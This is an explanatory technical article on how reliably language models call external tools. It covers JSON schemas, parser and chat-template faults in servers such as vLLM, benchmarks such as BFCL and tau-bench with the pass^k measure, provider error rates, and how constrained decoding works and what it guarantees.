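# How reliably language models call external tools: schema violations, argument errors and planning failures

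## How a language model calls an external system

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to look up an order, move money or send an email. In tool calling, also known as function calling, a developer describes the operations that a program offers. The model then writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names one of these operations and gives its arguments, and ordinary software reads the request and carries it out. Agents that book flights, edit code or issue refunds depend on these calls. A request with a misspelt field may never run, but a well-formed request with a wrong number probably will.

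A language model proposes a call, and either the developer's code or the vendor's servers run it and return the result. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software therefore always handles a bad request before it can take effect, and can reject the request if it has some way to detect the problem.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces tool calling to two papers from 2023. Toolformer showed that a model could learn, largely without human labels, when to call a calculator or a search engine, and ReAct had a model alternate between writing out its reasoning, taking an action and reading the result. In an early format described in Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, developers wrote the function definitions into the prompt itself. Anthropic later urged them to move to a dedicated structure that it considered more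 reliable. By March 2024 OpenAI's format had become a reference point for others, and *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* (Willison, 2024) described an openly licensed model trained to produce "OpenAI-style structured JSON functions". In November 2024 Anthropic open-sourced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives applications a common way to list a server's tools and call them (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). The fifth version of the MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

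### One refund, from schema to result

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop and asks for 40 euros back on an order. The shop's agent has two tools. `find_order` takes the customer's email address and returns the order, with its `order_id` and price. `create_refund` pays money back. The customer has not given an order number, so the agent must call `find_order` first. The call returns order A-1042, for which the customer paid 450 euros.

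For each tool the developer writes a tool schema, the machine-readable description of what the tool accepts. This is the one for `create_refund`:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "description": "Pay back part or all of the price of an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount":   { "type": "number" },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "USD"] },
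      "reason":   { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The notation is JSON, a plain-text way of writing named fields and their values. The part under `inputSchema` follows JSON Schema, a language for describing which JSON a program will accept. `properties` lists the fields, `type` sets the kind of value each can hold, and `enum` lists the only values allowed. A field is optional unless `required` names it, so a call may leave out `reason`. The last line forbids fields that the schema does not list, which would otherwise pass the check. The `description` guides the model, but no program enforces it.

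Vendors add their own rules. OpenAI's *Function calling* documents a strict mode in which `required` must list every field, and the developer makes a field optional by also allowing null. In this mode, the shop would have to list `reason` as required and accept null for it.

A correct call, once `find_order` has returned the order, looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR" }
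}
```

The serving stack is the set of programs that run the model, format its prompt and extract calls from its output. It first combines the conversation and the tool schemas into the single text that the model reads, following a set of rules called the chat template. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* explains that templates are needed because models differ a good deal in the input format they expect. OpenAI's servers place the schemas in the system message, the standing instructions at the head of the prompt, using a syntax the model was trained on. The schemas take up part of the text the model can read at once, and the developer pays for them as input.

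The model then generates its output token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). By default, the model determines whether to call a tool, which one, and how many times, though OpenAI lets the developer require a call, forbid calls or specify which function to call. In ordinary generation, a valid call is likely but not guaranteed. Constrained decoding can prevent malformed calls by blocking every token that would break the schema.

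The model's output is still text, and a parser has to find the call inside it, often in a notation specific to one family of models. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), which ran its models on vLLM, a common open-source server, lists the parser used for each model. The wrong parser can distort a model's scores. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one reasoning model with a parser for plain JSON, although the model wrapped its calls in its own format. The parser recognised valid calls in only 20.5% of cases. The model also appeared to score 97.5% on abstention, which means correctly calling no tool when none fits. Both numbers were artefacts of the mismatch, because a call that the parser cannot read looks the same as a decision not to call.

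Next, a program called a validator checks the arguments against the schema. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, and a developer can add further rules, such as a ban on refunds larger than the price of the order. The shop's code runs the refund only after validation. The result goes back into the conversation with an identifier that links it to the call, and the model either writes another call or answers the customer. The refund takes two rounds of this loop before the final reply.

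MCP has two kinds of error for failed tool calls. A protocol error reports a fault in the request itself, such as the name of a tool that does not exist. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the documentation for its TypeScript SDK, the model never sees this kind of error. Under the specification, the application may show it to the model, though the model is less likely to be able to fix it. A tool execution error reports rejected values, broken business rules or failures of the service behind the tool. It arrives as a result marked `isError: true`, and the application should pass it to the model so that the model can correct the call.

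MCP does not link the call to `find_order` with the call to `create_refund`. It has had no sessions since the July 2026 version, so a server that has to relate one call to the next returns an identifier, which the later call must include as an argument. The protocol treats an identifier like A-1042 as an ordinary string, and the model must copy it from the first result into the second call.

### Five ways to get the refund wrong

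Each of the following calls departs from the correct one in a single respect.

| What the model writes | Does a schema check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Broken JSON: the closing brace is missing | Yes. The text does not parse, so the check fails before it reaches any field |
| `"currency": "euros"` | Yes. `enum` permits only EUR and USD |
| No `currency` at all | Yes. `required` names the field |
| `"amount": 400` | No. 400 is a perfectly good number |
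| `"order_id": "A-1024"`, invented because the model skipped `find_order` | No. The schema accepts any string |

The first three fail on schema validity, which requires that a call parse, name an available tool and satisfy that tool's schema. These failures are a nuisance, but they are visible, no money moves, and the model may be able to try again.

The refund of 400 euros is worse. The customer paid 450, so even a validator that caps refunds at the price of the order will accept it. The call runs, the shop's software reports success, and the customer receives ten times the sum requested. This is a silent error, meaning a call that passes every check and runs but does the wrong thing. If the invented order number, A-1024, matches no order, the shop's software returns an error and the model can look up the right one. But if A-1024 is somebody else's order, the shop may refund a stranger's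 purchase, unless its code checks who owns the order.

A tighter schema helps a little. The developer could set a maximum for `amount`, or a pattern that every `order_id` must follow. But the developer writes the schema before the conversation starts, so it cannot contain the amount the customer will ask for.

### Three levels of measurement

Published figures on tool calling measure three different things, and a model can do very well on one and badly on another.

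Schema validity is the easiest to measure. It needs no answer key, so an operator can compute it on live traffic, but it doesn't detect errors that the schema allows. Verma tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two small and by now old models, on a sample of benchmark requests that each called for a single function. Both models produced correctly formatted calls every time without any constraint on their output, but their calls matched the function and arguments in the benchmark's answer key in 55.5% and 54.5% of cases, respectively.

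Comparing each call with an expected one catches those errors, but somebody has to write the expected call in advance, which confines the method to test sets. The best-known of these is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present as the de facto standard in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Its main method can scale to thousands of functions because it does not run them. The checker parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the function name, argument names and values as separate parts, and compares that tree with the reference. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this comparison tolerates differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about types. For example, a refund call would still match if it put `currency` before `amount`, but not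 if it gave the amount as the string "40".

A BFCL score is hard to interpret without knowing which categories of request it covers, and the category names can mislead. "Simple" means one function and one call. "Multiple" means that the model must choose among several functions but still make only one call, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out. "Parallel" requests need several calls to the same function, such as checking the weather in three cities, and "irrelevance" requests test abstention. In the single-turn categories that *Looped Language Models* examined, no call depends on the output of another, so a model could score perfectly without ever having to find an order before refunding it. The third version of BFCL added tasks that run over several turns and track the state of a simulated system. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025)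 describes this change but criticizes the benchmark for still relying heavily on syntax trees.

Call matching can also penalize an agent that completes the task. Suppose the agent first tries `create_refund` with a guessed number, receives an error, calls `find_order` and then refunds 40 euros correctly. The first call is wrong under any answer key, but the customer still gets the money. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Diagnosing with Insights* about labels that mark the first mistake in a trajectory (the full sequence of an agent's calls and their results). Capable agents often repair early errors, so the first mistake may not be the reason a task failed, and it may not even indicate that the task failed.

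Task success measures whether the external system ends in the required state, regardless of the steps taken to get there. The standard example is *τ-bench* (tau-bench), from the company Sierra (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It simulates two businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools. The shop has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer from a hidden script, and the agent has to ask for the information it needs. One scripted customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only the return or the exchange is possible, prefers whichever saves more money.

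When the conversation ends, a program gives a reward of 1 if two checks pass and 0 otherwise. The final database must be identical to the one that the correct changes would have produced, and the agent's messages must contain any facts the customer needed, in this case two sums of money. The agent can word its messages freely and look up as much as it likes, but any wrong or extra change to the database fails the task. In the refund example, any of the five faulty calls would fail the task if the agent left it uncorrected, including the one with 400 euros.

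Such a check works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected those with few or no successes for ambiguous instructions. They acknowledge that the check still misses some policy violations. An agent that processes a return without first asking the customer to confirm has broken the shop's policy, but it gets a reward of 1 because the database looks the same. Task success also doesn't show which call in a failed trajectory caused the failure.

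Later benchmarks use the same design in different settings. τ²-bench lets the simulated customer use tools too, as in a technical support call where the customer has to change a setting on the phone. *MUA-RL* (2025) counts 114 such telecom tasks in the benchmark. AppWorld, in which agents write programs that operate everyday apps, also tests the final state. According to the comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), its tests check for unintended changes as well as the intended one.

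### Counting repeated success: pass^k

A shop that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. A larger k can only lower pass^k or leave it unchanged. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, a code-generation measure of the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which can only rise or stay level as k grows.

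To estimate it, one runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k attempts consists of successes only:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Suppose the agent attempts the refund 8 times and succeeds 6 times. Then pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts and 15 ways to choose four of the six successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures any group of four attempts must contain a success. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%, and with so few trials this method tends to overestimate pass^4.

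An agent's pass^4 also depends on how its successes are distributed across tasks. An agent that succeeds 6 times out of 8 on each of two tasks has a pass^4 of 21%. Another that succeeds 8 times out of 8 on the first task and 4 out of 8 on the second has the same 75% average success rate, but its pass^4 is about 51%, nearly all of it from the first task.

The original results resemble the second pattern. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since surpassed, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. The model was evidently dependable on some requests and erratic on others, but an operator can't tell from the single-attempt average how many of each there are.

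## Calls that break the schema: how often they occur and what causes them

OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards developers' requests to the providers that host a given model, has counted schema errors across billions of live tool calls. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that their makers have published the trained parameters (the weights) and any company can run them, so several providers often sell access to the same model. The calls it returns differ substantially between providers, though in theory they should be much the same. Engineers have learned much of what they know about schema errors by working out why.

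### OpenRouter's counts on live traffic

Since August 2025, OpenRouter has tested the schema validity of every tool call that passes through its service by checking the JSON, the tool's name and the arguments separately.

Providers of the same model differed in how many of their calls passed and in how often the model called a tool. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reported that these differences were much larger than standard benchmarks would suggest. Customers could explain some of the differences, since one provider may serve an app with simple schemas and another an app with complicated ones. OpenRouter therefore reduced the weight of its largest customers, compared providers within single apps and checked that the schemas were similarly complex. Clark published only samples of the data because OpenRouter wanted to discuss the results with providers first.

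Providers of the same model differ most just after its release. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and six days later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found large differences between providers. By September most had converged. New models come with new chat templates and call formats, which serving software needs patches to handle properly.

In March 2026 OpenRouter began using its measurements to choose providers automatically. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) describes the system, which rates each provider about every five minutes on speed, the three checks and benchmark scores, and moves statistical outliers to the back of the queue for any request that includes tools. The error rate fell from about 8% to about 1% for GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, two models from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. For DeepSeek V3.2 it fell by a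 relative 16%.

OpenRouter also ran a corrected version of the airline tasks from τ²-bench. gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 53% to 55% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 69% to 74%, while the GLM models scored in line with Z.AI's own service. DeepSeek had the largest reported gain but the smallest proportional drop in errors, so fewer schema errors can't fully explain the higher scores. Part of the gain is also circular, because the system picks providers partly by their scores on these same tasks.

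OpenRouter sells this routing, so it benefits from reporting a large effect. Its comparison was also short, because the new system went live for these models on 10 March and Oliva published the results on 12 March. OpenRouter's documentation from late November 2026 mentions improvements but, instead of giving newer averages, refers readers to the figures on each model's page.

According to the same documentation, OpenRouter now computes the error rate over all requests in which the model finished by making tool calls, and counts a request as an error if any of its calls fails. If a model made five calls per request, each with an independent 2% chance of failing, its error rate would be nearly 10%. Other rules are lenient, since a call to a tool without a usable schema always passes, and OpenRouter does not blame the provider for a call that the customer's own length limit cut short.

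The error rate omits calls that the provider's parser fails to detect, because the response then looks like ordinary text. OpenRouter logs some of these cases, when the text begins with a tool's name in the model's own call notation, but does not count them as errors. A provider with a badly broken parser could therefore have a low error rate, although its benchmark scores would probably reveal the problem.

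### How Kimi K2 lost its calls on vLLM

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to them. On a test set of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls with the K2 model, all of them valid. An engineer then ran the same test on vLLM, an open-source server, and got 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the drop to three compatibility faults between the model and the server.

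The model had written most of the missing calls as plain text. A prompt normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and Kimi's template adds this marker only if the server passes the parameter `add_generation_prompt`. Kimi's code accepted the parameter through a catch-all for extra arguments. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only arguments that the code explicitly declares, so it dropped this one without a warning. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of starting a reply.

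The engineer found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface, which eliminated most of the failures. Moonshot then declared the parameter explicitly, and the engineer submitted a patch to make vLLM pass standard template parameters even when a model's code does not declare them.

The next fault appeared only in conversations that already contained a tool call. When an agent calls `find_order` without writing anything to the customer, the history may record that turn with an empty message. vLLM converted the empty string into its standard internal form, a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template was written to take a string, so it printed the list into the prompt, brackets and quotation marks included, just before the model's earlier call. Moonshot changed the template to handle both forms.

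In other cases the model wrote a readable call, but the parser discarded it. Kimi labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.find_order:0`, and vLLM's parser took the tool's name from the part between the full stop and the colon. Sometimes the model left out the prefix and wrote something like `find_order:0`, which caused an error because the parser had no full stop to split on. The model tended to omit the prefix when the history contained identifiers from another system, which it imitated. Moonshot's service avoids the problem by renaming all earlier identifiers before passing them to the model. The two prompt repairs also made the omission less frequent.

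| Run | Calls found | Valid calls | Schema errors | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 | 100% |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 218 | 30 | 88% |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 | 76% |

The last row uses the figures from the post's table. The post's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors instead, but the table is probably the better source because Moonshot also published 1,325 and 1,007 for vLLM.

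The repaired server produced more than four times as many valid calls, but the share of calls that were valid fell from 88% to 76%. About a thousand calls had vanished in the first run, so they were never checked against the schema and couldn't count as failures. Judged by the share alone, the broken server would have looked better. OpenRouter's error rate has the same weakness.

Among the 318 remaining errors, the engineer found calls to tools that the current request did not offer. For example, the model would call an image generator because one had appeared earlier in the conversation. The post describes this as a known hallucination of the model. Moonshot's service prevents it with the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the tools in the request. vLLM had nothing equivalent for Kimi at the time. Moonshot's perfect score is therefore the result of the model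 and the Enforcer together, and the 76% on vLLM is probably closer to how this version of K2 performs alone.

### Moonshot's vendor verifier

The 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test that the company released after users complained about K2's tool calls. It sends the same requests to each provider and reports two measures.

Trigger similarity measures whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as it does on Moonshot's own service. Precision, P, is the share of the provider's tool-calling responses for which Moonshot's service also made a call. Recall, R, is the share of Moonshot's tool-calling responses that the provider matched. The score is their harmonic mean, known as F1:

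$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The repaired vLLM server had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, which gives an F1 of 83.6%. Moonshot's own service averages only 84% when the company reruns it and compares the answers, because the model picks its words partly at random and does not always make the same decision twice. Moonshot accepts any score above 80% for this version of K2, and above 73% for K2 Thinking, a version that reasons at length before answering. By this measure, the fixes had restored the model's ability to decide when to call a tool. However, the measure takes Moonshot's decisions as the reference, so a provider gets no credit for a sensible call that Moonshot's service did not make.

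The other measure, schema accuracy, is the number of tool-calling responses that pass validation divided by the number of tool-calling responses. Moonshot's tables of 15 November 2025 show how far it varied between services running the same weights:

| Service | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
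| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

On K2-0905, the version in the vLLM case, five outside providers scored exactly 100%, while six services scored between 72% and 76%. Schema enforcement most likely explains the gap, though Moonshot does not record which providers used it. A provider's good result with one model is also weak evidence of how it will do with the next. DeepInfra scored 100% on K2-0905 but 86.9% on K2 Thinking.

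The results for Groq, another provider, show why a single measure is not enough. All 1,042 of its K2-0905 calls were valid, but its trigger similarity was only 69.5%, well below the threshold. A staff reply in Groq's *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls* says that the company had made its parser more aggressive at detecting failed calls, and that customers would get an error message and could then retry. If this parser was running during Moonshot's test, some invalid calls may have been counted as missing calls instead of schema violations.

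In April 2026 Moonshot AI made the test part of a larger set, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026). The set adds tests of image reading, long mathematical answers and coding, and begins by checking that the provider enforces the right settings for the model. Moonshot had found that wrong generation settings, such as the degree of randomness, accounted for a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for K2 Thinking. The company also began giving providers early access to new models so they could test their servers before release.

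The newest results are from October 2026. Ubicloud's *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* reports 100% schema accuracy for newer Kimi and DeepSeek models on vLLM 0.31 with constrained decoding enabled. Ubicloud, a cloud company, had previously maintained its own modified copy of vLLM to get this result. Without enforcement, Kimi K2.6 had reached 92% on vLLM 0.28, according to Blanco's *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling* (2026).

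vLLM leaves this setting off by default, Blanco adds, because it breaks some other models, including gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. The default differs for Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. vLLM's *kimi k3 tool parser* enforces the format when the developer requires a call, or when the developer leaves the choice to the model but marks a tool as strict. An operator who installs vLLM and changes nothing may therefore still see the kind of errors that Moonshot's Enforcer removes.

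### Quantization, parsers and templates

Oliva reports that when one provider returned worse tool calls than another, OpenRouter more often than not found the fault in the parser. Customers often suspect quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run, but OpenRouter had seen no measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone. Oliva regards the parser faults as a problem with the serving software, not a sign that the provider is cutting corners.

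There is less published evidence on quantization than on parsers. Oliva cites an analysis in which providers running at very different precisions scored nearly the same on GPQA-Diamond, but that multiple-choice science test involves no tools. Oliva also argues that Kimi K2's official weights already come at a low precision, so a provider that runs them at that precision has not degraded the model. Moonshot takes quantization more seriously and includes a test with very long answers, partly because short benchmarks can miss the damage.

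In controlled experiments for *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) changed only the software around Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. With the template and parser that the documentation recommends for the wider Qwen2.5 family, vLLM found no calls in 200 requests. Replacing either one alone recovered none, but replacing both recovered 196. The official score of the same weights on one category of the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 0.00 to 0.96.

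The parser was written for calls in one kind of wrapper, but the model used another, so the original server returned normal responses with an empty list of calls and no sign of a problem. When Wang and Sang later extracted the JSON from 100 of those responses, 97 contained a call that fitted the schema. They ruled out a parser bug because, in a replay of 4,254 responses, the parser had accepted every call it should have.

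This mismatch hid more calls as the models got bigger. The server reported zero calls for both the 7-billion-parameter model and the 32-billion one, but per 100 problems it missed about 21 apparent calls from the first and 80 from the second. On the τ-bench shop tasks, the same repair raised the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10 out of 115, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with working calls, this model was too weak to solve many more tasks.

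A server can also reject a request before the model runs. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same tool request to four servers. Ollama rejected it for the small models Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because their template files did not declare tool support, while llama.cpp ran the same weights and returned an answer in text. vLLM on its default settings rejected the request for both models they tried, and SGLang accepted it but left the call in the text. Their test software saved Ollama's rejections as ordinary model messages, so a careless analyst would have scored Phi-3 and Gemma-3 at 0% even though Ollama never passed either model the request.

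Even when Ollama accepted the request, the prompt could lower the share of valid calls. When Tang and Zheng added a plain list of the tools and an example of the call format, the average share of valid calls from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 23% to 82%. They ran each model only eight times, so the exact figures are unreliable, but all five Qwen sizes improved. Llama-3.2 did better with its own call format, and switching to a purely textual one cut its share from 60% to 44%.

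*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found similar quirks while testing something else. llama.cpp could not parse Llama-3.1-8B's calls in 34 of 85 trial requests. SGLang turned the same first request into a prompt 364 tokens longer than the other servers did, so the model received different text.

Speed optimizations and schema enforcement can also cause faults. One user reported in *Bug Report* that Kimi K2.6 produced truncated JSON on vLLM when a smaller model drafted tokens ahead of it to save time. The same technique had worked with Kimi K2.5. Another user found in *tool_choice* that forcing GLM-5.2 to call a tool made vLLM crash or hang, because the model produced special tokens that the grammar did not allow for. Each fault comes from a single report, but both fit Blanco's account of why vLLM leaves enforcement off.

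### Which errors belong to the model

NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) is a rare attempt to separate failures caused by the model from those caused by the software that serves it. In June 2026 NVIDIA tested seven open-weight models on Dynamo, its serving software, with 36 to 48 short requests each. It attributed 32 of the 51 failures to Dynamo, including some timeouts, and the other 19 to the model or to causes it had not yet determined. With a newer development version of Dynamo, the total fell to 25, with 9 attributed to Dynamo. Kimi K2.6 improved most, from 22 failures in 36 requests to 2, because the older version had left many of its calls unparsed in the reasoning text.

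gpt-oss-120b failed 14 of 48 requests on both versions. NVIDIA attributed 12 of the 14 failures to causes other than Dynamo. For example, the model made one call where the request needed several, or answered a simple calculation in text instead of using the tool. A parser cannot fix these failures because the model never wrote the missing calls. They are not schema errors, and OpenRouter's three checks would miss them.

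Some schema errors do come from the models themselves. Wang and Sang gave Llama-3.1-8B a single tool, for running test code, but in 22 of 100 problems it tried to call the function it had been asked to write. A more detailed schema did not help, but strict enforcement removed all 22 errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most of the models it examined regularly gave wrong values as well as wrong types, so a schema check would catch only some of their errors.

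The Kimi results suggest that this kind of error is becoming less common. On vLLM without full enforcement, the share of tool-calling responses that failed the schema check was 24% for K2-0905, 13% for K2 Thinking and 8% for K2.6. vLLM also changed over the same period, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the newer models. Even 8% would be a serious problem for an agent that makes dozens of calls per task. A provider can remove these errors by enforcing the schema.

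Some faults in the serving stack produce calls that pass every check. In six of the nine Dynamo failures in NVIDIA's newer version, text inside an argument resembled a marker the parser uses to find the end of a call. With Gemma 4, the parser cut off a database query at that text and returned what was left as a normal call. vLLM documents a similar weakness in its Kimi K3 parser.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* describes a failure that the model and the server both contributed to. While Qwen3-32B was writing a file path, it gave the highest probability to a special marker that opens a new turn, where an ordinary character belonged. One server let the marker through, which broke the call. llama.cpp's grammar blocked the marker, and the resulting call was well-formed but had one character missing from the path, so the failure was no longer visible.

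Closed frontier models are hard to compare with open-weight ones, because Moonshot's verifier, NVIDIA's probes and OpenRouter's March results all concern open-weight models. OpenRouter publishes an error rate on every model's page, but customers send different schemas to different models, so the rates are a poor basis for comparison. The fairest counterpart to a closed model is an open-weight model on its own maker's service, where the same company controls the weights, the template and the parser. K2 produced no schema errors in 1,286 calls under those conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro also passed all 46 requests on NVIDIA's servers, so a well-matched outside server can also produce valid calls. The best open-weight models probably have little or no disadvantage in schema validity when the server suits them and enforces the schema, but their users run a larger risk of choosing a provider whose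 server does neither.

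## Constrained decoding: how it works and what it guarantees

Moonshot's Enforcer and the strict modes of OpenAI and Anthropic all use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. This can eliminate nearly all schema errors, but it doesn't ensure that the model picks the correct value from those the schema allows.

### From schema to mask

Before generation starts, the serving stack compiles the tool schema into an automaton or a grammar. An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them, and its current state determines what text may come next. A simple automaton is enough for a flat schema like that of `create_refund`. If objects can nest to any depth, the software needs a grammar that also tracks which brackets are still open.

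The server then repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, as it would without a constraint.
2. The grammar engine works out which tokens could continue a valid output from the current state.
3. The server sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives it a probability of zero. This is the mask.
4. The server rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, samples one token and moves the automaton to its next state.

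The arguments for `create_refund` must start with an opening brace. After `"currency":`, the model can only choose EUR or USD, while `order_id` can contain almost any character. The model can't close the object until it has included all three required fields, so it can't leave out the currency. It also can't add a field called `refund_amount`.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the masked probability of the next token as

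$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s' \in V_C(s_{<t})} P(s' \mid x, s_{<t})$$

Here $P$ is the model's own probability for the token $s_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the text so far, $s_{<t}$. (Their version also includes any reasoning the model has already written, which is part of $x$ here.) $V_C$ is the set of legal tokens, and the bold 1 equals one for a legal token and zero for any other. $Z_t$ is the total probability the model gave to legal tokens, which must be greater than zero for there to be a token to sample.

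The second step used to be slow. The schema's rules apply to characters, but a single token may contain several characters, such as a closing quotation mark and the comma after it. The engine therefore has to check whole tokens against the current state, and vocabularies often have more than 100,000 tokens. In older implementations, generation paused while the engine did this.

In Verma's tests, a JSON constraint slowed generation in vLLM 0.23 by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 when the engine handled eight or more requests at once. Verma had expected a factor of at least two. With eight requests, Qwen3-8B dropped from 1,155 to 908 tokens per second and Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063. The engine probably now prepares the mask while the model is computing, but Verma measured only the overall speed and can't confirm this. The requests were school maths problems with a JSON answer, so a large set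 of tool schemas might slow generation more.

### The wrong currency becomes more likely

Suppose that the agent has written the refund call up to the currency value, and that each possible value is one token. The customer paid in euros.

| Value | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| EUR | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| euros | 0.30 | 0 |
| USD | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The legal tokens have a total probability of 0.7, so the mask divides 0.5 and 0.2 by 0.7. The format is now certain to be valid, but the wrong currency is more likely than before. Without the mask, 30% of the calls would have failed the schema check and moved no money. With it, about 21 of those 30 percentage points become calls with the correct currency, and about 9 become calls in dollars.

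If a model tries to write "euros" where the schema allows only EUR or USD, it has evidently chosen the right currency but the wrong spelling. Masking doesn't take this into account. It divides the probability of "euros" between EUR and USD in proportion to the probabilities they already had, so the model can still output USD and issue the refund in dollars without triggering an error.

In this example the shop could get the same 71% and 29% by discarding every invalid value and sampling again from the same prompt. The two methods can give different results when a value takes several tokens. Suppose EUR consists of the tokens "E" and "UR", and USD of "US" and "D". The model starts with "E" 60% of the time and with "US" 40% of the time. After "E" it is equally likely to continue with "UR" or with "uro", which gives the invalid value "Euro". After "US" it always writes "D". Discarding the invalid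 values would give 43% EUR and 57% USD. Masking gives 60% EUR and 40% USD, because both first tokens are legal and the mask removes "uro" only after the model has chosen "E". Masking therefore makes the correct value more likely if the customer paid in euros and less likely if they paid in dollars.

Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a finished output $Y$ shows where the difference comes from:

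$$P_C(Y \mid x) = \frac{P(Y \mid x)\;\mathbf{1}[Y \text{ is valid}]}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

The product in the denominator depends on the output's token sequence, so masking can change which of two valid outputs is more likely. But because the product is never greater than 1, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that masking can't make a correct output less likely, as long as the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same and the schema allows the correct output.

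The last condition fails if, for example, the customer paid in pounds, because GBP isn't in the `enum`. An unconstrained model would probably write GBP and the validator would stop the call, but a constrained model has to write EUR or USD, so the call goes through. A developer can avoid this by having the schema also allow a value such as null for when no listed currency is right, and having the shop's code block the payment when the model returns that value.

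### Strict modes

OpenAI introduced schema enforcement in August 2024. Its earlier JSON mode ensured that the output was JSON, but not that it followed a particular schema. Okoone's launch summary, *Introducing Structured Outputs to the OpenAI API*, reports that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 scored 100% on OpenAI's test of complex schemas, while the older gpt-4-0613 scored less than 40%. More than a year of development separates the models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the constraint, and neither model is current. Anthropic released a public beta in November 2025 and made the feature generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

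With both companies' APIs, a developer turns on enforcement for a tool by adding `strict: true` to its definition. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, this guarantees that the tool's name is one provided in the request and that the arguments follow the schema. In its example, a booking tool needs the number of passengers as an integer. Strict mode ensures that Claude passes the integer 2, where it might otherwise pass the word "two" or the digit in quotation marks.

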